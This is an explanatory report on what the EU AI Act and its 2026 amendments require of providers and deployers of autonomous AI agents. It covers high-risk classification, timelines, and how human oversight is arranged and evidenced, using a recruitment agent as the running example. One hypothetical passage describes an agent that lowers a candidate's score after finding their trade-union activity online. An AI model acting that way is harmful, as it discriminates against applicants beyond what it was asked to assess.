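# What the EU AI Act requires organizations to prove about autonomous AI decisions

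## What the AI Act is, whom it binds and when its duties apply

The EU AI Act, in full the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Officially numbered Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, it entered into force on 1 August 2024 and binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and requires openness about some others, such as chatbots. Companies that make the large models that many systems run on have separate duties. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) (the Omnibus) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full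 effect in 2028.

When a clerk rejects a job application, the employer can ask the clerk for the reason and name the manager who assigned the task. If software makes that decision autonomously, there may be nobody to ask, so the employer depends on records. The AI Act specifies some of what those records must contain and who must keep them. It is harder to determine whether the rejection must be traceable through them to a person who allowed it, partly because of the kind of law the Act is.

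### A product-safety law for software

The drafters took the Act's structure from the EU rules for goods such as medical devices and toys. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, includes terms borrowed from those rules, including conformity assessment, CE marking, withdrawal and recall.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its maker must show that it meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which range from data quality to logging and human oversight. This process is called the conformity assessment, and the CE marking shows that a system has passed. An independent testing organization, called a "notified body", assesses some systems. Among the sensitive uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies, according to recital 43 of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database,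 so the maker of a hiring tool, for example, does its own assessment.

After selling a system, the maker must keep collecting information about its use to identify anything that needs correcting. National market surveillance authorities can intervene at any point. A withdrawal stops further supply of the system, while a recall takes it out of use where customers already have it.

This structure suits a lift. The manufacturer proves that the design is safe, keeps the file and reports accidents, but doesn't have to document each ride. The structure fits an AI system that decides about people less well, because one approved design may produce thousands of decisions, each about a different person and each open to dispute. A conformity assessment provides evidence about the design. Evidence about an individual decision, such as a rejection, has to come from the duties that apply while the system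 runs, which are less extensive.

### One agent, three organizations

The Act mainly regulates AI systems. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. The Commission's non-binding guidelines divide this definition into seven elements, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur lists as a machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs and interaction with surroundings. Adaptiveness is optional because the definition states only that a system "may" show it, so a system that never learns after installation can still qualify.

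A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The language models behind well-known chatbots are examples.

The two most important roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

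The Act does not define an AI agent, meaning here an AI system that plans and carries out several steps through software tools with little human involvement. The articles and annexes of the Omnibus mention the technology once, in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for the technologies a notified body is competent to test. "Agentic AI" appears there under code AIH 0401, the entry for emerging technologies that no other code covers. The code creates no duty for anyone who builds or uses an agent. Agents fall under the same rules as other AI systems, and the duties that apply depend on what people use the agent for.

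Take an employer that receives more applications than its staff can read. It licenses an AI agent that screens the applications, ranks the candidates and sends rejections by e-mail. Three organizations stand behind each of those e-mails:

- The **model provider** trained the general-purpose AI model that reads the applications and writes the text. It owes the duties for models, mainly documentation and, for the most capable models, the management of larger risks.
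- The **agent provider** is a software firm that built the agent on that model and sells it under its own brand. The Act's term for such a firm is "downstream provider". Because Annex III covers recruitment, this firm will carry the bulk of the high-risk duties.
- The **employer** is the deployer. It has a shorter list, which concerns how it uses the agent, who watches over it and which records it keeps.

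The rejected candidate has no duties and no place on the Act's list of "operators", but does have some rights.

An organization's role under the Act depends on what it does, whatever its contracts call it. If the employer hires programmers to build an agent and then runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer, because the definition of "putting into service" includes a system for one's own use. More likely, the employer becomes a provider by accident, when it buys a general office assistant and sets it to rank candidates. Under Article 25, a company that changes an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's role. As amended, the article obliges the original provider to cooperate by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider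 has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the documentation it needs to fulfil them.

The Act assesses a system by its "intended purpose", which includes the uses the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A software firm that promises in its brochure to "find your best applicants" will therefore struggle to argue later that it sold a neutral text tool.

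If the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the agent, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, generally takes over supervision of the provider from the national authority. In the example, the two firms are separate, so the national authority still supervises the agent.

### Good results and good control

The duties on these organizations fall into two groups, though the Act itself does not draw this distinction. Output-quality duties concern how accurate, robust or unbiased a system's results are. Governance duties concern how people and organizations control the system, record what it does and answer for it, and they apply even when every result is right.

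Bias is the clearest example of a problem with output quality. Suppose the agent learned from a company's past hires, who were mostly men, and now scores women lower. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for such biases in its data and correct them. The Omnibus lets the provider process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, for this purpose under strict conditions. For example, the provider may use sensitive data only if other data would not suffice, and must delete it once the bias is corrected.

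One governance duty concerns the contract between the agent provider and the model provider. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model, tool or service inside it to specify, "by written agreement", the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Without that agreement, the two firms have broken the rule even if the ranking is fair, and the Omnibus made this breach punishable by a fine. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models must comply even if their models are open-source.

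The two groups partly overlap. Logs help engineers find errors and also let an outsider reconstruct who did what. The Act puts logging and human oversight in the same section as accuracy and robustness, and the legislators postponed all of these requirements together.

### The timetable since July 2026

Under the original Act, most of the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus took effect days before that. The table takes the new dates from the Omnibus text in the Official Journal and the unamended dates from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, an unofficial copy of the Act's provision on dates.

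| Date | What starts to apply | Effect on the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, most prohibitions | Agent provider and employer must support their staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies, authorities and national penalties | Model provider has duties |
| 2 August 2026 | All provisions without a date of their own, including transparency duties; Commission fines for model providers | Candidates who chat with the agent must learn that it is an AI system |
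| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Marking may concern an older agent that writes text |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Logging, oversight, quality management and the employer's duties as deployer |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | None |

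Models have their own transition period. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, and that the Commission could impose penalties on model providers only from 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on that day.

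In December 2026, then, the AI Act does not require the employer to keep high-risk logs for its agent or have a trained person oversee it. The employer must give its staff some support in understanding AI, although the Omnibus softened that duty too. Employers must "take measures" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Data-protection law applies throughout, as the amended Article 2 makes explicit.

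Parliament and Council explained the delay in recitals 2 and 40. The technical standards for compliance were late, as were the Commission's guidance and the national authorities that were to supervise providers. They argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs more than was justified. In recital 40 they urged the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in good time, but the new dates are fixed in the text, so the duties will start on 2 December 2027 even if the standards and guidance are not ready.

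Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before its starting date must meet the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 applies this exemption to the system's type and model, so if the agent provider lawfully sells one copy in November 2027, it may go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. A private employer's hiring agent can stay exempt indefinitely, but systems intended for public authorities, such as a city council's hiring agent, must comply by 2 August 2030.

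How long the exemption lasts depends on the words "significant changes", which Article 3 does not define, although it does define "substantial modification", a different term with a different purpose. The recital's phrase "individual units" fits machines better than software that its maker updates every month. A security patch surely doesn't count as a significant change. Replacing the model that does the ranking looks significant on any ordinary reading, and since model companies replace their models often, an agent that runs on someone else's model may not stay exempt for long. It is unclear whether updates in between count, such as rewording an instruction to the model or connecting another database, and it will remain so until the Commission or a court decides.

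Dates in anything written in 2025 or early 2026 need checking. Many guides from that time give 2 August 2026 as the date for hiring tools and other Annex III systems, which was correct at the time. A European Commission question-and-answer page from spring 2026 still listed August 2026 and August 2027 as the next steps. The first recital of the Omnibus also gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all rules apply, although the Omnibus itself then moves that date by a year.

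### Harmonised standards and where they stand

The Act states its technical requirements in general terms. For example, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically, but the Act does not specify a file format or, for most systems, which fields to record. European standards are supposed to supply those details.

The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The Commission asks one or more of the three recognised standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to draft a standard. It reviews the result and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though this "presumption of conformity" can be rebutted. A provider may also prove compliance in some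 other way, usually with more work and less certainty. If standards fail to arrive, the Commission can write "common specifications" as a substitute.

Three standards bear most directly on evidence about autonomous decisions, and they have got to very different points.

**Quality management** is furthest along. EN 18286:2026 sets out how a provider should set up and maintain its internal system for complying with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July as the first published standard supporting the Act. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, links it to Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management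 system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as its date of application.

The strength of the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives is less clear than the announcements suggest. In its request for the standards, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out quality management (Article 17). The Omnibus refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which would include Article 17, but the paragraph concerns future standards that jointly serve the AI Act and other product laws. A careful agent provider will follow EN 18286 and also keep its own proof of compliance.

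According to the latest public information, the standards for **logging** are still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC sent a draft of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), prEN 18229-1, to national members for comment in May 2026. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, wrote in June that this draft and its international companion, ISO/IEC 24970, both serve Article 12, the Act's logging requirement, and that neither was final. The international text was further along at that point, at the last draft stage before publication.

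**Human oversight** comes last. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of draft prEN 18229-3, appeared in August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The drafters must now address the comments and produce a final text, which the Commission must then review and cite. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to citation. At that pace the oversight standard could still arrive before December 2027, though the delays that forced the postponement give no reason for confidence.

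This order affects the recruitment agent's provider, which can already follow a cited standard on how to run its compliance department. It has only drafts for the records and controls that would show what happened to a particular applicant. If it builds to a draft, it bears the risk that the final version differs.

Outsiders have a hard time following this work. DIN sells the oversight draft at prices from 105.20 euros, so anyone who wants to comment on what "oversight" should mean must first buy it or find a library that has it. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

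## Which autonomous decisions count as high-risk

The duties that start in December 2027 will bind the recruitment agent's provider and the employer only if the agent is a high-risk AI system. That depends on what the system is for, not on how independently it acts. A program that only suggests an order of candidates to a recruiter is high-risk, while an agent that pays out a million euros without human approval may not be.

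Article 6 of the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are used in regulated products or for one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III. A system used for a listed purpose is not high-risk if one of four exceptions applies, but the exceptions do not cover systems that profile people.

Much of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission wrote them partly for national authorities, which will probably use them as a starting point.

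The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines on high-risk classification yet. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a help page for companies, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and adoption was to follow. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, reports on several new Commission documents and meetings but not on final guidelines. The law firm Slaughter and May knew of no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, wrote that the Commission had announced it would adopt them by the end of 2026.

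### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Those laws must also require a third party to assess the product's conformity.

The Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed this route. A safety component is now one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not count, unless a malfunction would endanger health and safety. For example, an AI system that only decides which lift answers a call, to reduce waiting time, is not a safety component. It would be one if it also controlled the doors and could open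 them between floors. A third-party assessment that product law requires only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer counts.

In June, before these changes became law, the law firm Osborne Clarke read the Commission's draft guidelines as extending this route to more products than businesses had assumed (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The Commission will have to bring that part of the guidelines into line with the new definition. The recruitment agent is not part of any regulated product, so its classification depends on Annex III.

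### The list in Annex III

Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Working in one of these areas is not enough to make a system high-risk. The European Commission regards the list of uses as exhaustive, so an authority cannot extend it by analogy to other harmful decisions. The Commission can add a use through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

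For employment, point 4(a) covers AI systems used to recruit or select people, in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers the time after hiring, including decisions on working terms, promotion and dismissal, task allocation based on personal behaviour or traits, and performance monitoring. Everyday matters such as office seating are too minor to count.

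A system is on the list if its intended purpose includes a listed use, even if no customer ever uses it that way. The provider defines the intended purpose, so it can and must classify the system before selling it.

The Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. One of its examples is a tool that checks job applicants' backgrounds and labels them as low, medium or high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but the employer may move "high risk" applicants down the pile, or remove them from it, before the caseworker opens any. To "evaluate candidates", a system only has to appreciably influence the decision. Without this rule, providers could avoid the high-risk class by adding a nominal approval step. Human review is part of the oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

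### Four exceptions, and how profiling removes them

Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that do only minor work. A system needs to meet just one of four conditions to qualify for the exemption. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Exception | An AI system that qualifies | An AI system that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Marks documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
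| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in finished work | Replaces a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Audits anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
| Preparatory task | Gives an official the legal provisions that bear on a case | Recommends how to decide the case |

In practice, a system can be exempt if it handles files without evaluating them, such as software that organises CVs in a searchable database. Software that scores the CVs is high-risk. The European Commission makes an especially fine distinction for job descriptions. An AI system that writes one from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt, but if the system itself determines which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk because it affects who has a chance of getting the job.

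The Commission's draft gives conflicting instructions for borderline cases. It says a system that meets one condition is exempt, with no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk. But the Commission also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly and in light of the general rule that an exempt system must not materially influence a decision. An authority that follows the second instruction will end up assessing the system's influence. Osborne Clarke warned that the exceptions could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

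Human involvement matters here only as evidence about the task. It can help a provider show that the system's work is preparatory, or that a person had finished the assessment before the system processed it.

None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Predicting how well a candidate would do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The rule also covers profiling of people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions could qualify for an exception, but it remains high-risk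 because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

A system listed in Annex III cannot use the exceptions from high-risk status if it profiles people. Profiling alone does not make an unlisted system high-risk. For example, a shop's recommendation software may profile customers without falling under Annex III.

A provider that relies on an exception decides on its own, but it has to document the decision. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must write down:

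- the system's intended purpose and why it falls under Annex III
- which exception applies, and why
- why the system does not profile anyone.

The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified registration but still requires it. Market surveillance authorities may request the written assessment at any time and can penalise a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages companies that buy such a system to check the database.

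### Agents made of several parts

A software firm might try to avoid the high-risk class by building its agent with a separate part for each task, such as converting CVs into a common format, removing duplicates, ranking the candidates and sending the e-mails. All of these except the ranking look like narrow procedural tasks. The Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that e-mails applicants to acknowledge their applications.

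In the draft, the European Commission rules this out by treating several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly applies the same principle to "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The harmless parts then lose their exceptions, so the high-risk duties cover the part of the recruitment agent that sends the rejection as well as the part that ranks candidates.

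A component falls outside the high-risk category only if it is separable and contributes nothing to the decision. A calendar tool that finds interview times for candidates a recruiter has already chosen would probably qualify.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a system combines parts from different firms. An employer might connect one company's ranking tool to another company's e-mail agent. The maker of the ranking tool is still responsible for that tool, but neither supplier built the combined system. An employer that assembled the system and runs it under its own name is probably its provider.

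### Declared purpose and open-ended use

Classification by purpose suits software with one job, but a general assistant can both draft letters and rank CVs, and its provider cannot know in advance what a customer will ask for. Critics can therefore object that classification under Article 6 depends on what a company wrote about its system before the sale, although the risk depends on what the agent does afterwards. A provider might call its agent a productivity tool and not mention recruitment.

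Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. This applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help a provider whose examples or advertising promote that use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

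The draft takes a good but severe approach to evasive marketing. Capable assistants can rank CVs, and managers will foreseeably ask them to, so a provider that sells such an assistant for general use without clear exclusions is selling a high-risk system under the draft. Most providers will presumably write the exclusions. Their assistants will still be able to rank CVs, but responsibility will shift towards the customers who use them for this.

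The answer works less well for agents that choose their own steps. Suppose a manager tells an agent to clear an inbox that contains job applications, and the agent moves the promising ones to the top and archives the rest. If the provider had consistently excluded recruitment, neither the provider nor the manager intended a high-risk use. The principle about linked actions doesn't change this, because it also depends on an intended high-risk purpose. The system may therefore fall outside the high-risk class, although it treated the archived applicants as a hiring tool would.

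### How a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25(1) describes three ways in which a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on a provider's duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

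In the first case, the parties may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

The third case covers the office assistant that an employer uses to rank job candidates. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, so the employer must prove that the system meets the requirements, even though the employer had no part in designing it.

Much therefore depends on how the original provider marketed the assistant. If the provider left high-risk uses open, the assistant was high-risk from the start, and an employer that uses it for recruitment remains a deployer. If the provider clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the same employer becomes a provider. An employer would be wise to keep copies of the terms, instructions and sales pages from the day of purchase, because it may need them to show whether it is a deployer or a provider.

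### Five agents

**The recruitment agent** is clearly high-risk because it filters applications and evaluates candidates, both of which Annex III lists. It can't qualify for an exception because it profiles candidates.

An agent that decides which of an online shop's customers get refunds is not high-risk, because Annex III's entries for essential services cover public assistance, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, but not refunds for ordinary purchases. This remains true even if the agent refuses refunds without human review or profiles customers who return too much. It would become high-risk if the shop's provider added a function that estimates which customers can afford to pay in instalments, because the agent would then be assessing creditworthiness.

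**An invoice-paying agent**, which checks suppliers' bills and transfers the money, is not on the list either. Scoring suppliers' credit is a separate use, for which the European Commission distinguishes between companies and people. A tool that assesses a company's creditworthiness from its balance sheet is not high-risk. Freelancers count as natural persons, and Annex III covers their access to work. If the agent used its records to rank freelancers for the next assignment, it would be selecting people for work and would be high-risk. Comparing their offers is not high-risk, provided the system does not in effect select or exclude the person.

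**A coding agent** writes, tests and installs software. Programming is not a listed use, but the agent could become high-risk if its provider intended it to run safety controls in the electricity supply, since critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas. An agent that only writes code for such a control system is not automatically high-risk because the system is. A more common case is a manager using the agent to rank programmers by productivity. This evaluates workers' performance, which point 4(b) covers.

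A general assistant that a manager uses to sift CVs may or may not be high-risk. Under the draft, it is high-risk if its provider sold it for every kind of office work without consistent exclusions. If the provider did exclude recruitment, the employer may have changed the assistant's purpose and become a provider. That is fairly clear if the employer told its managers to use the assistant this way, but much less clear if one manager pasted in a dozen CVs against company policy. The Act doesn't specify how many uses change a system's purpose, and the manager's conduct looks more like misuse, which the Act distinguishes from intended purpose. The European Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

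### Duties outside the high-risk class

The Act attaches few duties to the refund, invoice and coding agents. The prohibitions in Article 5 still apply, as they do to every AI system. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The AI literacy duty and the model provider's own duties also still apply.

Transparency duties depend on what the agent does. Customers who chat with the refund agent must be told that it is an AI system, but this duty doesn't apply to an agent that pays invoices without interacting with anyone. The Commission adopted final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported.

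Even the requirements for output quality differ greatly from those for a high-risk system. The Omnibus also lets the refund agent's provider use sensitive personal data to check for bias, but does not require such checks.

The AI Act does not require a company whose agent can spend all the money in the company's bank account to log the payments, assign anyone to oversee the agent, or record who authorized it to pay. Other laws, including the GDPR, may require some records, and a sensible company will want its own.

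## Human oversight: the ability to intervene and its use

From December 2027, people must be able to watch the recruitment agent, overrule it and switch it off. Article 14 requires the agent's provider to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the employer to appoint those people. Neither article requires a recruiter to approve each rejection before the agent sends it. Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for some biometric systems.

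### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk AI system "effectively" while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, during both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality. For a recruitment agent, the main such risk is probably discrimination that remains after the bias checks.

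The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the system might hold every rejection e-mail for 24 hours before sending it. The provider might also require the employer to have recruiters reread some of the rejected applications each day.

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first is to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter, for example, needs to know that the agent often misreads career breaks, not just that AI makes mistakes, and needs a display that makes a sudden jump in rejections easy to see.

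Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily. This is a modest requirement, because a recruiter can know about automation bias and still rely too heavily on the agent's output.

The next ability is interpreting the output correctly. If the agent gives a candidate 72 points, the recruiter has to know whether the score means the candidate met 72% of the listed criteria or ranked above 72% of the other applicants. In a weak field, those two meanings could lead to opposite decisions.

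Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An agent that e-mails candidates a second after scoring them leaves overseers no time to override the score. Its provider would have to build in a delay or let the employer reopen the application afterwards.

The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Stopping a recruitment agent halfway through a batch could leave the employer unsure which candidates have been told what. In a safe state, the agent would presumably send no more e-mails, unread applications would stay in the queue and the employer could see which candidates had already received a decision.

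A provider can demonstrate all this before it sells the system, with design documents, user trials and a test of the stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes that an assessor check whether operators can supervise the system and take control at any time, whether the organization has documented its oversight arrangements, and whether tamper-evident logs record what the system does. The paper distinguishes controls, which verify processes and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All its checks on oversight are controls, so a recruitment agent could pass every one of them even if its overseers never caught a mistake.

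### Whom the employer must appoint

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article does not define these terms.

Competence and training are the easiest to document, with qualifications, course records and job descriptions. Authority is harder to document. A recruiter has little authority if stopping the agent requires the consent of the manager who is waiting to fill the vacancy. A written delegation is some proof of authority, and a past case in which a recruiter stopped the agent is better proof. Support presumably includes enough working time, since even a well-trained reviewer can't do much with a few seconds per application.

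The employer must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions. If the employer has reason to think the agent may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

Lawyers disagree about whether the employer must carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it need not, because the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation. On this reading, providers would have to design measures that deployers do not have to use.

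The text supports a stricter reading. Article 26(1) requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". That freedom makes sense only if deployers have to implement the measures. An employer that ignored an instruction to reread 5% of rejections would have a weak defence.

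Gardhouse and colleagues' argument is stronger where the instructions are vague. If the manual's only instruction is to "ensure appropriate human oversight", the employer has nothing specific to follow and an authority has little to check. The opposite problem is just as likely. A cautious provider might write that a qualified recruiter must review every decision, which protects the provider but may be more than the employer can do. Employers should read this part of the manual before they sign the contract.

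### Approval, live monitoring and later review

Article 14 does not specify when people should step in, and the timing affects what evidence their oversight leaves. For example, a recruiter can approve each of an AI agent's rejections before it goes out, watch the agent work and stop it if something looks wrong, or review its decisions afterwards.

| Arrangement | Evidence it leaves | What remains unproven |
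|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A name, a decision and a time for every case | Whether the reviewer read the application |
| Live monitoring with power to stop | Duty rotas, alerts, interruptions and the reasons for them | Whether a day without interruptions was free of problems or nobody was paying attention |
| Later review | The cases examined, the errors found and the corrections made | Whether the cases outside the sample were right |

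How much of this the organizations must record depends largely on the Act's logging rules.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 paper on kinds of human involvement, classes human oversight under Article 14 as a form of "human on the loop", in which a person supervises a running system and can intervene. The paper disputes that the apparently stricter "human in the loop" arrangement, in which a person approves each action, is always the safest. A reviewer who approves every output without examining it takes part in each decision but oversees nothing, so well-run monitoring may protect people better. Data-protection law has its own test of human involvement, and an employer can meet that test but fail Article 14's, or the reverse.

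Approval can also miss problems in the steps that led to a proposed action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that it covers only whether one proposed action is acceptable at that moment. Suppose the recruitment agent searches the web, finds that a candidate is active in a trade union and lowers the candidate's score. The reviewer then sees an ordinary CV with a low score and a request to approve the rejection, which looks reasonable.

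Kaptein and colleagues would keep human approval because a person who sees everything the agent has done so far can exercise judgement that no automated rule can replace. But a large group of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, so they would have the system request approval selectively and show the reviewer the relevant history. For the recruitment agent, that could mean sending a recruiter only the cases in which the agent used information from outside the application.

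Live monitoring can reveal patterns that no single application shows. A display of rejection rates might reveal within hours that the agent rejects women too often, which a recruiter couldn't tell from reading one rejected woman's CV. Someone still has to decide beforehand which figures to display and how large a change justifies stopping the agent.

### Two reviewers and 4,000 applications

Suppose the agent screens 4,000 applications a day and the employer assigns two reviewers, each with six hours a day for the task. If they check every application without pausing or talking to anyone, they have 10.8 seconds for each, enough to read the score and the latest job title.

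For comparison, participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates, which is 48 seconds per CV. At that pace, the two reviewers would review 900 applications a day, and the employer would need nine to review all 4,000 in a day.

If the reviewers take a 5% sample instead, they have 200 cases and 216 seconds for each. That is enough time for a recruiter to read a CV, compare it with the job description and write a sentence about the result.

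If reviewers check every case, the employer can show an authority 4,000 approvals a day, each with a reviewer's name. If the system also stores the times, the records will show that each reviewer decided a case every 10.8 seconds for six hours. Such records prove that a person was present, but they are poor evidence of effective oversight and may even help to prove that the oversight was ineffective.

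The sample can support a claim about how well the agent works. If it is random and the reviewers find two wrong rejections among 200 cases, the agent is probably getting about 1% of the day's 4,000 cases wrong, or 40. An estimate from a single day is rough. With 40 errors, there is about a 13% chance that the day's sample contains none of them, though over a working week the reviewers would almost certainly find some. If the agent suddenly got much worse, they would probably notice within a day.

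The sample does little for an individual candidate. If the agent wrongly rejects someone, there is a one-in-twenty chance that a reviewer will see the file. In the example, the reviewers correct two mistakes, and the other 38 remain uncorrected.

An employer can combine the arrangements. The reviewers might use half of their 200 slots for a random sample and half for candidates just below the cut-off, where a small error is most likely to change the result. The agent could hold all rejections until the review is over, so that reviewers can correct errors before candidates are notified. The Act sets no minimum time per case or share of cases, so the employer has to justify its choice. All these figures are also based on the assumption that a reviewer with enough time will recognise an error.

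### Whether reviewers correct a biased system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this assumption on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

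The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One decided alone, another received advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the third received advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make the professionals more selective. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

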